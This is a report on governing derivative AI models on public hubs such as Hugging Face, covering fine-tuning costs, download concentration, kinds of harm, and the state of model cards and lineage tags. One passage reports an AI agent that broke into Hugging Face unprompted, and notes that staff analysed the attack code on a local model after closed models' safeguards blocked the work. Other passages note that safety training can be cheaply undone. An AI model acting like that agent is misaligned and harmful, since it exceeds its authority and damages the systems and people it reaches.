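# Governing lightly fine-tuned derivative models on public model hubs

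## Derivative models and the hubs that host them

A model hub is a website where people publish AI models for others to download, much as programmers publish code on GitHub. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than three million models. Companies and research groups train a small number of these from scratch, at great expense. A large share of the rest are derivative models, made by people who changed an existing model a little and uploaded the result, often with few notes on what they did. Governing these models means settling questions such as what an uploader has to disclose, how to tell which model a derivative came from, whether the original licence still binds, who tests the result and when the hub should remove it. These questions are harder than they sound, largely because derivatives are so cheap to make.

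### How people make a derivative

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short description of how to calculate with them. If a company publishes a model with 8 billion weights at the usual 16-bit precision, each weight takes up two bytes and the download is 16 gigabytes. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and it takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. One Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, would need about 500,000 hours to do this, which would cost about a million dollars at $2 an hour, excluding staff, data and failed runs. These are round numbers for an imaginary model, but the order of magnitude is right. When other people build new models from its weights,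 the original is called their base model, or parent.

Suppose a lawyer in Lisbon wants the model to answer questions about Portuguese law. The lawyer collects 20,000 questions and answers, about 10 million tokens in all, and continues training the model on them. The result is a fine-tune. By the same arithmetic, it takes around 20 minutes of H100 time, less than a millionth of what the company used. Further training on this small scale is called light post-training. In practice, memory is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Training stores several extra numbers for every weight, bringing the total to around 16 bytes per weight, so the job needs about 128 gigabytes, which is more than one 80-gigabyte chip can hold. Renting a few chips for an afternoon costs tens of dollars. The fine-tune is again a 16-gigabyte file, and it can't be distinguished from the original by its size or shape.

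The lawyer could save most of even that expense with an adapter, a small file of added weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. If a table of weights W in the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA trains two thin tables beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the adapted model calculates with W + BA. Together the thin tables hold 131,072 numbers, against almost 16.8 million in W. Across the whole model, the adapter comes to about 40 million numbers, or 80 megabytes. A good gaming graphics card can train it for a few dollars. An adapter does nothing alone, so whoever downloads it has to load it on top of the right base model.

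Quantization stores each of a model's weights less precisely, which takes minutes and requires no new training. A 4-bit version, for instance, allows each weight only 16 different values, with a scaling factor for each small block of weights. This shrinks the 16-gigabyte model to about 5 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop, but introduces some rounding error into everything the model calculates.

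A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The models need the same internal shape, and in practice they nearly always share a parent. Someone might average the legal fine-tune with another person's fine-tune for mathematics, hoping for a model that is good at both. This too takes minutes on an ordinary computer and produces another 16-gigabyte file. The person who makes the merge may never have seen any of the training data.

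People also stack these steps. A fourth person can quantize the merge, and a fifth can train an adapter for the quantized version. A user who wants to know what went into the resulting model then depends on every contributor having recorded what they did. Testing a model with any care can easily take longer than making it.

### What a hub stores, and which hubs there are

Each model on a hub has its own repository, which holds the weights, the settings that software needs to load them, and usually a record of earlier versions. The repository's page shows the model card, in which the uploader describes the model, and labels for the licence, the task and, if the uploader named one, the parent model. It also shows how many times the model has been downloaded and how many users have liked it. Hugging Face scans files for malware, but nobody there reviews a model before it goes online, so anyone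 with an account can publish one.

Hugging Face accepts nearly every kind of model, and it also hosts datasets and small applications called Spaces. Civitai specialises in image and video generation. A typical upload is an adapter that reproduces a drawing style or a character, with sample pictures. ModelScope is Alibaba's own platform. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes how Alibaba releases its Qwen models there and on Hugging Face in parallel. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer, and its library offers mostly quantized models that start with a single command. Google's Kaggle grew out of data-science competitions and hosts models alongside datasets and code notebooks. The same derivative can be on several of these sites. Almost all published counts cover only Hugging Face, so they understate the total.

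One company therefore sets most of the rules, and it may soon have a new owner. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia hardware (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In late October, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department had begun asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

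### How many derivatives there are, and who makes them

Huang put the hub's size at more than 3 million models and 18 million users. For 2025, Hugging Face's spring report on the state of open source (2026) gave just over 2 million public models and 13 million users. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company's summer report showed the number of public models growing from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in about seven months, or by around 2,500 a day. Fortune (2026) dated that report to 14 August. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report, gives about 2 million new repositories for the first ten months of 2026. That figure presumably includes datasets and Spaces, since it is so much larger than the growth in models.

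The best-documented family of derivatives descends from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 Qwen-based models on the hub, 2.6 times Meta's total, with Google second at 82,506. Through the first seven months of the year, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day, and not only in the weeks after a big release. 凤凰网 relays an autumn figure above 170,000.

Counts of Qwen derivatives vary with who is counting and what they include. Hugging Face counted 113,000 in the spring, but more than 200,000 when it included every model that its uploader had tagged "Qwen". Alibaba told Fortune in August that there were more than 300,000, about twice the hub's own count that month. Alibaba may be including models on other platforms or defining derivatives more loosely. Even the strict counts depend largely on what uploaders choose to declare about a model's parentage.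 The summer figures for Qwen, Google and Meta total about 290,000, a tenth of all models on the hub. The rest are derivatives of other bases, models trained from scratch, and derivatives that do not name a parent, but these totals don't show how many there are of each.

The number of base models that matter is much smaller. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainline models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta to measure who builds the leading open language models and who uses them.

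Much of the modifying happens outside those companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) combines weekly download figures going back to June 2020 with manual annotations and a record of which models derive from which. Hugging Face drew on this work in its spring report. Developers without a company or university behind them accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% by 2025, and at times for more than half, while industry's share fell from around 70% to roughly 37%.

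These percentages are shares of downloads, so they don't show that hobbyists have overtaken the laboratories. If a hobbyist quantizes a company's model and 100,000 people download the smaller version, all 100,000 downloads count for the hobbyist, although the company did nearly all of the work. Hugging Face describes these individuals and small groups as people who quantize, adapt and redistribute base models. Many of them publish in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire reports that Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub, so someone who wants Qwen in that format will mostly find other people's conversions. The number of repositories that declare GGUF grew by 464% in seven months, against 16% for Transformers, the hub's standard library for loading models. The third-largest source of derivatives, after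 Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models, so models built from those copies are derivatives of derivatives.

Large companies also build on existing models. According to The AI Wire, most American models with more than 100 billion parameters released in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

A growing part of the traffic comes from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Hugging Face's summer report included a new dataset on coding agents that call the hub directly. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 67.8% of that agent traffic in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July, when nearly a quarter came from agent software not yet named in the dataset. These shares vary too much from month to month for a ranking of agents to mean much, and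 they don't measure how much of the hub's total traffic comes from agents.

According to 凤凰网's account of the autumn report, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories on the hub in September. The monthly number of Spaces created by such software rose from about 3,000 in April to 6,500 in September. Agents' true share of new repositories is probably higher, because an agent that does not identify itself looks like any other user. A person may well have asked for each of those repositories, but publishing through an agent takes that person less effort. Documentation has always depended on an uploader sitting down to write it, and an agent can publish a model without anyone doing so.

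According to The AI Wire, the summer report described a prolonged break-in at Hugging Face by an AI agent that nobody had told to attack. Hugging Face knows of no earlier case. When its staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff finished it on their own machines with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model.

### How concentrated downloads are

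Most of these models have hardly any users. Hugging Face's spring report said that about half of all models had fewer than 200 total downloads, while its summer report gave the share as 85.6%. Growth cannot explain the jump. Even if every model added between the two counts had stayed below 200 downloads, the share would have reached only about two thirds, so the two reports must have counted differently. The later figure is safer to use because it came with a full tally of 2.96 million repositories, but the gap is a reason not to treat either figure as exact.

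The pattern is steadier among the most-downloaded models. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took a snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026, and a community analysis on Hugging Face totaled downloads by account instead of by model.

| Group | Share of downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 models (0.01% of all) | 49.6% | Hugging Face, spring 2026 |
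| Top 1.5% of models (about 44,000) | 99.2% | The AI Wire, summer 2026 |
| Top 10 models | 24.8% of the top 3,000's | Friedman, July 2026 |
| Top 100 models | 53.4% of the top 3,000's | Friedman, July 2026 |
| Top 500 models | 79.1% of the top 3,000's | Friedman, July 2026 |
| Top 50 accounts | 80.22% | Community analysis on Hugging Face |

Another circulating claim, that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads, cannot be right as stated. With 2 million models on the hub, 0.0015% is 30 models, and even the top 200 account for only 49.6% of downloads. A shorter period would not explain the figure either, because the top 100 models in Friedman's July snapshot had little more than half of the sample's downloads, and their share of the whole hub must be lower. The most likely explanation is that a fraction was mistaken for a percentage. As a fraction, 0.0015 means 0.15%, or between 3,000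 and 4,400 models depending on the date. A 95% share for that many models is consistent with about half for the top 200 and 99.2% for the top 44,000. Alternatively, the figure may measure something other than downloads across the whole hub.

Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. The most downloaded is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. Users and their programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. It is a derivative, fine-tuned from a shortened version of an older Microsoft model. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those above 100 billion for 1%.

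Part of this comes from how downloads are counted. Automated systems fetch the same small file repeatedly, for instance every time a company tests its software, and Hugging Face acknowledges that this inflates the counts of small models. A hospital that downloads a fine-tune once and runs it for two years adds only one download. The summer report also cautions that activity on the hub does not measure private use or market share. Download counts also do not show whether the most popular models are the best ones.

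The concentration of downloads mostly helps anyone who has to check models. A hub could cover nearly everything people download by checking some 44,000 of its three million repositories. That is still too many to review by hand, but automated tests could cover them. The remaining 0.8% of downloads still matters. Friedman's sample implies around 2.8 billion downloads, apparently in a single month, and if the summer proportions hold for that month, more than 20 million of them went to the long tail. Few other people have tried these models, and their makers may already have abandoned them. Interest in an open model typically peaks straight after release and, according to research cited in Hugging Face's spring report, lasts about six weeks on average, but the files usually stay online for much longer.

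## Separating harms of volume and unclear origin from harms of misuse

When a derivative causes harm, the right response depends on how the harm came about. An identity check at sign-up would not have prevented an honest mistake, and a longer form would not have helped if the uploader lied on it. A hub can easily waste limited staff time on a remedy that doesn't address the cause, so it helps to sort harms by cause before choosing remedies.

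Misuse is harm that someone intends or knowingly helps to cause. A volume harm occurs because there are too many models to check, compare or maintain, even if every uploader is honest. A provenance harm occurs because the record of a model's parent, data, licence and maker (its provenance) is incomplete or wrong.

### Three questions to ask about a harm

To tell these apart, imagine changing one fact about the hub and leaving everything else as it is.

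1. Would the harm remain if every uploader and user were honest?
2. Would it remain if the hub held a hundred models instead of millions, with the troublesome model among them?
3. Would it remain if every model had a correct record of its parent, data and maker?

Harms on a model hub can be classified by what would end them. Misuse harms would end if people acted honestly, volume harms would end if the hub were smaller, and provenance harms would end if the hub had correct records of each model's origin. Some harms would end under more than one of these changes, so the hub can choose where to intervene. A harm that would remain after all three changes comes from an ordinary defect, which the model would have on any website.

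"Honest" here means only that people don't deceive anyone or intend harm, so an honest uploader can still be careless or wrong. The figure of a hundred is arbitrary, but a few people could get to know a hundred models well. Current records are far from perfect. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models that found a missing or incorrect critical metadata field in 96% of them.

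### Five cases

| Case | If everyone were honest | If the hub held a hundred models | If all records were correct | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical fine-tune has lost its caution unnoticed | Remains | Probably ends | Mostly remains | Volume |
| A merge has the wrong licence | Remains | Mostly remains | Ends | Provenance |
| Nobody can find a good model | Remains | Ends | Mostly remains | Volume |
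| Someone sells a model for an illegal purpose | Ends | Remains | Mostly remains | Misuse |
| Someone re-uploads a banned model under a blank name | Ends | Mostly ends | Mostly ends | Misuse, hidden by volume and missing provenance |

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a general model on medical exam questions and uploads the result. The parent model responded to reports of chest pain with advice to call an ambulance, but the fine-tuned model responds with a diagnosis. The clinic deceived no one. It trained the model on questions that reward a confident diagnosis and tested only whether the answers were correct. An accurate record of the model's origin would list the parent and the exam questions. An expert might guess from this record that something had gone wrong, but only a test would confirm it. On a hub with a hundred models, somebody could run that test on every new upload. This is therefore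 mainly a harm of volume, although a small hub that tested nothing would have the same problem.

A wrong licence can also be an honest mistake. Someone might merge two fine-tunes of Meta's Llama, one of them mislabelled as Apache 2.0, and copy that label to the merge. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that Llama's own licence includes a list of forbidden uses, while Apache 2.0 does not allow for one. People who download the merge may then break terms they have never seen. A wrong label misleads users on a hub of any size. If the records correctly traced both fine-tunes back to Llama, the person merging them would know which terms applied.

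*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) shows that good models do go undiscovered. It tested more than 2,000 models from four families and found little-used ones that clearly beat the popular versions. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best of these correctly answered 96.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular version, and cost the same to run. More than 90% of the overlooked models had no documentation of the results that set them apart. A correct record of each model's parent, data and maker would not have supplied those results either. If there were only a hundred models, a determined user could try them all.

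Selling a model built for fraud is the plainest case of misuse. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to write messages that convincingly impersonate banks, then sells it to fraudsters. The seller needs the hub only for storage, and buyers already have the link, so the number of other models there hardly matters. An accurate record of who made the model would help the police, but it wouldn't stop the model from writing the messages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have identified variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

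Suppose the hub bans the fraud model, and the seller uploads it again from a new account, with an empty model card and a string of random letters as its name. The harm would end if everyone were honest, but it would also mostly end if the hub had far fewer models or if every model had a correct record of its origin. A moderator overseeing a hundred models would notice the upload and look into it, but among three million it doesn't stand out, because so many honest uploaders also leave their model cards empty. A correct record would identify the files as a copy of the banned model. The seller is exploiting problems of volume and provenance that honest people created, so a hub can make this kind of misuse harder without knowing the seller's motives, for example by comparing new files with banned ones.

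### Why a test of the parent is not a test of the derivative

In the medical case, the clinic may well have chosen the parent model because it did well in safety tests. Those tests recorded how the parent's original weights responded to one set of prompts. Once the clinic changed the weights, the responses could change too, and nobody was required to repeat the tests.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) makes the general argument that evaluating a base model provides little information about its derivatives. A company may release a model that has passed its evaluation, and other people may then make derivatives, some of which would have failed. Nothing ensures that anyone evaluates these derivatives before people use them, and the gap between the model that passed and the models in use widens with each generation.

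Their main evidence is that people can deliberately undo a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. This shows that a parent model's good safety result doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned version will be safe, but it doesn't show how often well-intentioned fine-tuning goes wrong. Medical models give more direct evidence. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, Qwen3-8B scored 5.60 and a medical fine-tune of it scored 4.50. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that unsafe responses rose by 59.6 percentage points in one medical fine-tune of Llama and fell by 35.8 points in another, Aloe-Beta, whose training data included safety examples. Aloe-Beta was compared with the raw Llama model, which had plenty of room for improvement. Even so, a user could not have predicted from the parent's result whether fine-tuning would make the model more or less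 safe.

The parent's evaluation is still useful, because a derivative usually keeps most of what its parent knows. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge from a model's main training is hard to remove, while current safety training often fails after a small amount of further training. A user should therefore assume that a derivative has any dangerous knowledge its parent has, but someone still needs to check whether it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the parent does. Merges and quantized copies need the same check, since both kinds of change can weaken safety behaviour.

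### What it would take to check every model

If each derivative needed its own check and each check took five minutes, reviewing 3 million models would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The hub is also growing by around 2,500 models a day, which would keep another 38 full-time reviewers busy.

Reviewing the backlog looks affordable. If each reviewer costs $100,000 a year, it would cost $12.5 million, about a thousandth of what Nvidia has agreed to pay for Hugging Face. The bigger problem is that a reviewer can learn little in five minutes. They could read the model card, see whether it names a parent and a licence, and spot an openly illegal purpose. The clinic's fine-tune would pass, since nothing on its page is wrong. The merge would also pass unless the reviewer looked up its parents. For the model with the blank page, the reviewer would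 have nothing to read.

A more serious check might take a working day per model, or 12,000 working years for the whole hub. Checking only the 44,000 or so models that get nearly all the downloads would take 176 working years. At five minutes per model, one person could check them all in less than two years.

Software can do much of the reading. To find a varied set of fine-tunes to test for *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) started with about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models. A keyword filter left about 1,300. A language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each model card, on the task, method, data and safety, and the two researchers read only the top-scoring cards. A hub could do the same at a much larger scale. But this procedure judges what uploaders wrote about their models, so it can miss changes they don't know about, as in the clinic's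 case.

### Whether rarely downloaded models do any harm

One could object that nearly all of this checking would be wasted, because hardly anyone uses most derivatives. The download figures and likes both support this. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 967,002 models that were at least 180 days old and at least 300 megabytes, which excludes new models and most empty repositories. Only 66,909 of these, about 7%, had at least two likes. Many of the others may not be worth using, since Kahana and colleagues found that the vast majority of uploads in their sample were low-quality or broken.

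A flaw in one popular model can also reach more downloads than a flaw shared by many rare ones, which makes the objection look stronger still. In Friedman's July snapshot, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone gets about 220 million downloads a month, while all the models outside the 44,000 most popular get a little over 20 million combined. A flaw in all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would therefore reach roughly ten times as many downloads as a flaw shared by all of those less popular models, which make up nearly the whole hub.

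Download counts are a poor basis for this comparison, though. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file, including requests that fetch only information about the file. A program that checks each morning whether a model has changed can therefore add a "download" every day without fetching any weights. Popular small models attract much of this traffic, so the true ratio is probably well below ten.

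A million people using the same faulty model will probably notice the fault, and one developer can fix it. If those people are spread across 10,000 fine-tunes with the same fault, each group of a hundred users has to discover it separately, and 10,000 uploaders have to fix it, many of whom no longer maintain their models. Users of less popular models also have less documentation to help them. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer model cards with more code examples, even when the comparison was limited to models with at least two likes.

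Harm isn't proportional to downloads. The fraud model may have twelve downloads, all by fraudsters. Its blank copy has few because the seller wants few. The good model has few because nobody can find it, and that lack of downloads is itself the harm.

A model's download count doesn't include all of its use because, as Lambert and Brand point out, a cloud service may store a copy and serve its customers from that. But they also find that all the usage data they could obtain correlates strongly with downloads from Hugging Face. This makes a large hidden audience unlikely for a model with few downloads, although their evidence concerns the main releases of established developers more than obscure derivatives.

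People may also use a model as a parent for others, and downloads of its descendants don't count toward its own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of derivation from the original. A flaw that seems to belong to thousands of rare models may therefore come from one ancestor. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* observes that when developers publish neither data nor code, their design decisions become the defaults downstream. Checking popular parents is an efficient way to prevent many faults in rare models, but it cannot detect faults that later uploaders add.

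*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured this kind of reach for 16,977 models that a security database had flagged, for example because loading their files could run hidden code. The study searched public code on GitHub, the parent models that uploaders had declared, and the applications on Hugging Face.

| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
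|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories |
| As parents of fine-tunes | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tunes, with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One small sentiment classifier appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 applications and had 24 fine-tunes, only four of which had switched to a safer file format. The model's own download count does not show this reuse or the file formats of its fine-tunes.

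The study supports critics of the objection less than these numbers suggest. The sentiment model had more than 655,000 downloads, so it was already popular. More than three quarters of the flagged models appeared in no public code, and over 99% had no declared fine-tunes. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model, and the most frequently mentioned one exists for software tests. However, the study could not detect private code, undeclared parents or copies under other names.

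Even if no weights are copied, a new model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's faults and style of refusing. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem, because developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. A model with fifty downloads could supply the training data for one with a million, and the connection would not show in either download count.

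A hub that has money for only a few thousand careful tests should spend it on popular models and on the models that many others are fine-tuned from. It should not ignore the rest, because misuse needs few downloads and a rarely downloaded model can still be the basis for others. For these less popular models, cheap automated checks of every upload and an easy way for users to report problems make more sense than careful review of each one.

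### What a smaller hub would lose

Hosting fewer models would end the harms of volume, but having many models also has benefits. Hugging Face describes communities that have formed around particular fields and languages and keep reusing one another's work, even when their total downloads are modest. People most often use models from their own region, and developers often choose the ones that best represent their language. A Portuguese legal model with eighty users may therefore be serving its intended purpose. Governments can fine-tune an open model on local data and run it on domestic hardware, under their own laws. Small models with a few hundred million parameters handle search, tagging and document processing at a fraction of the cost of the largest ones.

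Even people who want tighter control accept much of this. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of the most capable models off public sites but leave less capable models broadly available. They count fine-tuning for neglected languages, lower barriers to entry and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights.

Public weights are especially important for auditing. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Kahana and colleagues could test 2,000 models, and Han and Takahashi could compare fine-tunes with their parents, because anyone could download the files. If the clinic had kept its model private, no outsider could have discovered that it no longer responded cautiously. Public weights alone do not allow a complete audit, because without the training data and code, an outsider can often establish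 that a model misbehaves but not why.

A large number of models is also less useful when people can't find the one they need. In experiments by Kahana and colleagues, a model picked at random from the Llama 3.1 8B family answered about 60% of test questions correctly, against 71% for the best official version. A user who can't tell the derivatives apart does better to ignore them all, as most users apparently do. But a hub that kept only its hundred most-downloaded models would have removed the overlooked model that scored 96% in mathematics, along with the Portuguese legal one. Better testing and search are therefore more promising remedies for volume harms than a limit on the number of models.

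## What uploaders declare: model cards and lineage tags

Anyone who wants to test, compare or find a derivative starts from what its uploader wrote about it. On Hugging Face, the uploader can describe the model in a model card and name its parent in a lineage tag. Both are voluntary and the hub doesn't check their accuracy, so the record of where three million models came from depends on what their uploaders happened to write.

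### What goes into a model card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while they were at Google. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written cards, describes it as a structured account of a model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. According to Chae and colleagues, Hugging Face built the format into its hub after members of the team moved there. The original proposal suited a laboratory that had trained a model itself and could describe everything that went into it, but an uploader who merges two other people's fine-tunes can vouch only for the merging.

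On the hub, a card is a text file called README.md. The company's current documentation, Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, divides it into two parts. The body is free text, in which the uploader should describe the model, its uses and limits, how they trained it and how well it did in tests. Above the body is a metadata block, written in a simple format called YAML that the hub's software can read. These are the main fields:

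| Field | What the uploader enters | What the hub does with it |
|---|---|---|
| license | A standard licence, or "other" with a name and link | Shows it on the model's page |
| language | Language codes, such as "pt" | Lets users filter by language |
| library_name | The software that loads the model | Shows users how to load it |
| pipeline_tag | The task, such as text generation | Lets users filter by task and chooses a demo |
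| datasets | Training datasets hosted on the hub | Links to them |
| base_model | One parent, or a list of parents | Shows the parent and places the model in a tree |
| base_model_relation | Fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge | Sorts the model by type; the hub infers the type if the field is blank |
| new_version | A newer model that replaces this one | Links to the latest version |
| model-index | Test results and their source | Displays the scores |
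| tags | Any other labels | Lets users filter by them |

Uploaders can also report carbon emissions, for example, or add a tag that puts a warning in front of the page. None of these fields is compulsory, because cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. Leaving out the library has a practical drawback, though, because the hub no longer treats an unlabelled model with a standard settings file as a Transformers model if its repository was created after August 2024.

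### How lineage tags build a model tree

When an uploader enters IBM's Granite 3.1 as the base model of a new fine-tune, the hub shows Granite as the parent on the new model's page, and users can list every model tagged with Granite as its base. If someone then quantizes the fine-tune and tags the fine-tune as the parent, the quantized copy becomes Granite's grandchild. Together, these tags form a model tree. A merge should list all its parents, so a family that contains merges is strictly a network. Other hubs use the same idea. OpenCSG's *Model Tree*, for example, groups fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations under a base model.

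*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed such families from the metadata of 1.86 million models. The Granite 3.1 family had 147 members across five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so the remaining 128 models must all descend from one of those two.

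If one of the two fine-tunes had a fault, anyone responsible for the family could use the tree to find the models that might have inherited it, but IBM's own tests would be of little help. The hub could also ask the two uploaders for better cards, which would improve the documentation of most of the family's ancestry. Some families are much deeper, with chains of nearly 40 generations.

### One fine-tune with two cards

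Take the Portuguese law model again. Suppose the lawyer trains it with a standard tool and uploads whatever card the tool produces. It might look like this:

```
---
library_name: transformers
tags:
- generated_from_trainer
---
# results-final-2

A fine-tuned version of an unknown model on an unknown dataset.

Intended uses and limitations: more information needed
Training and evaluation data: more information needed

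learning_rate: 2e-05
train_batch_size: 8
num_epochs: 1
```

The parent is "unknown" because the lawyer had copied it to a folder on their own computer, so the tool never saw its name on the hub. The settings at the bottom are accurate, but they are of little use to someone who doesn't know what the model is for. A careful uploader might write this instead:

```
---
language: pt
license: apache-2.0
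library_name: transformers
pipeline_tag: text-generation
base_model: example-lab/base-8b-instruct
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets: lisbon-lawyer/pt-law-questions
---
# pt-law-8b

Answers questions about Portuguese employment and housing law.
For lawyers who will check the answers. Not for tax or criminal law.

Training: 20,000 questions and answers, one pass. Law as of June 2026.
Accuracy: 78% of 500 unseen questions (parent: 61%).
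Safety: refused 41 of 50 requests to help with fraud (parent: 48).
Known fault: about 1 answer in 20 cites an article that does not exist.
Upkeep: corrections until the end of 2027, in the Discussions tab.
```

The language and task let a reader decide within seconds whether to read on. The licence helps a law firm decide whether it may use the model in its business, though the parent's terms must allow this too. The parent's exact name lets the firm look up those terms, the parent's test results and any later reports of faults. The model's relation to its parent helps the firm decide what to test again, since a fine-tune usually departs further from its parent than a quantized copy does. A reader can judge from the dataset whether its questions resemble their own, and whether their planned test questions were in the training data.

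The sentence about intended users rules out using the model for a public advice line, and a lawyer can see from the date which recent reforms the model can't cover. The accuracy line helps a reader choose between the fine-tune and its parent. With 500 questions, chance could move either score by about four percentage points, so a gain of 17 points is unlikely to be luck. The safety line is a reason for caution because the fine-tune helped with nine of the 50 fraudulent requests and the parent with only two. Anyone planning to open the model to the public would want to test this further. Because of the known fault, a user should look up every cited article. The upkeep line helps a developer decide whether to build a product on the model.

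The lawyer could fill in the metadata block in about two minutes, because they already know all of it. The accuracy and safety lines might take a day of testing. Disclosure rules for uploaders have to account for that difference.

### How many models have a card

Researchers have counted cards and lineage tags several times as the hub grew.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card. It used Llama 3, a language model, to read the other cards, and about 35% of those had no useful information about the model's origin. In all, about 60% of models had no card or one that was uninformative about ancestry, though some of those cards may describe the model's use well. The 60% also includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name.

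Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. The median card had 238 words, but a few very long ones, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the average to 436. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) report that some people had mistakenly uploaded model weights in place of the card, which probably explains such lengths. They counted 753,881 models without a card in December 2025.

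Two further studies counted lineage tags. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found one on 29.6% of models, while only 7.1% named a training dataset in their metadata. In *TensorDex*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to save storage by recording only the differences between a derivative and its parent, which requires knowing the parent. In March 2026, only 25.8% of repositories had usable information about a model's parent.

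| Study | Models counted | No card | Some record of ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | over 800,000 | 36% | about 40%, from the card |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 33% | not reported |
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1.92 million | not reported | 29.6%, from the tag |
| Bajcsy and Keyrouz | 2.31 million | 33% | not reported |
| Lan and colleagues | 2.75 million | not reported | 25.8%, from the tag |

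The share of models without a card has barely changed while the hub has nearly tripled. The drop in lineage tags between the two most recent counts may come from different definitions, so it is not good evidence of a trend. It is also unclear how many untagged models have a parent to declare. Lan and colleagues class 99.6% of all models as fine-tuned, which would mean that nearly every untagged model has a parent. That seems too high, since reinforcement learning is one of the hub's largest categories and many of the models in it are small game-playing programs trained from scratch. But even if half of the untagged models had no parent, about a million derivatives would still be missing a tag.

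Popular models are more likely to have a usable lineage tag. Lan and colleagues found none on 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth of models, compared with more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile for downloads. Some of the untagged popular models are presumably base models, which are correctly left blank.

### What the cards leave out

The most recent large study of documentation completeness is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026). It used a program to collect the documentation for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads into a standard set of fields. The program found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. These models are among the better documented on the hub, since their uploaders named datasets more than five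 times as often as uploaders in general.

Some of the study's lowest figures are probably too low because its program missed text in the model cards. It found a meaningful description for only 0.22% of the models and a statement of intended use for none. Under Hugging Face's guidance, both belong in the free text, where a program designed to read labelled fields can easily miss them. In a much smaller sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% discussed uses for which the model was unsuitable. The study's figures for licences and datasets are more reliable because uploaders enter these in the metadata block.

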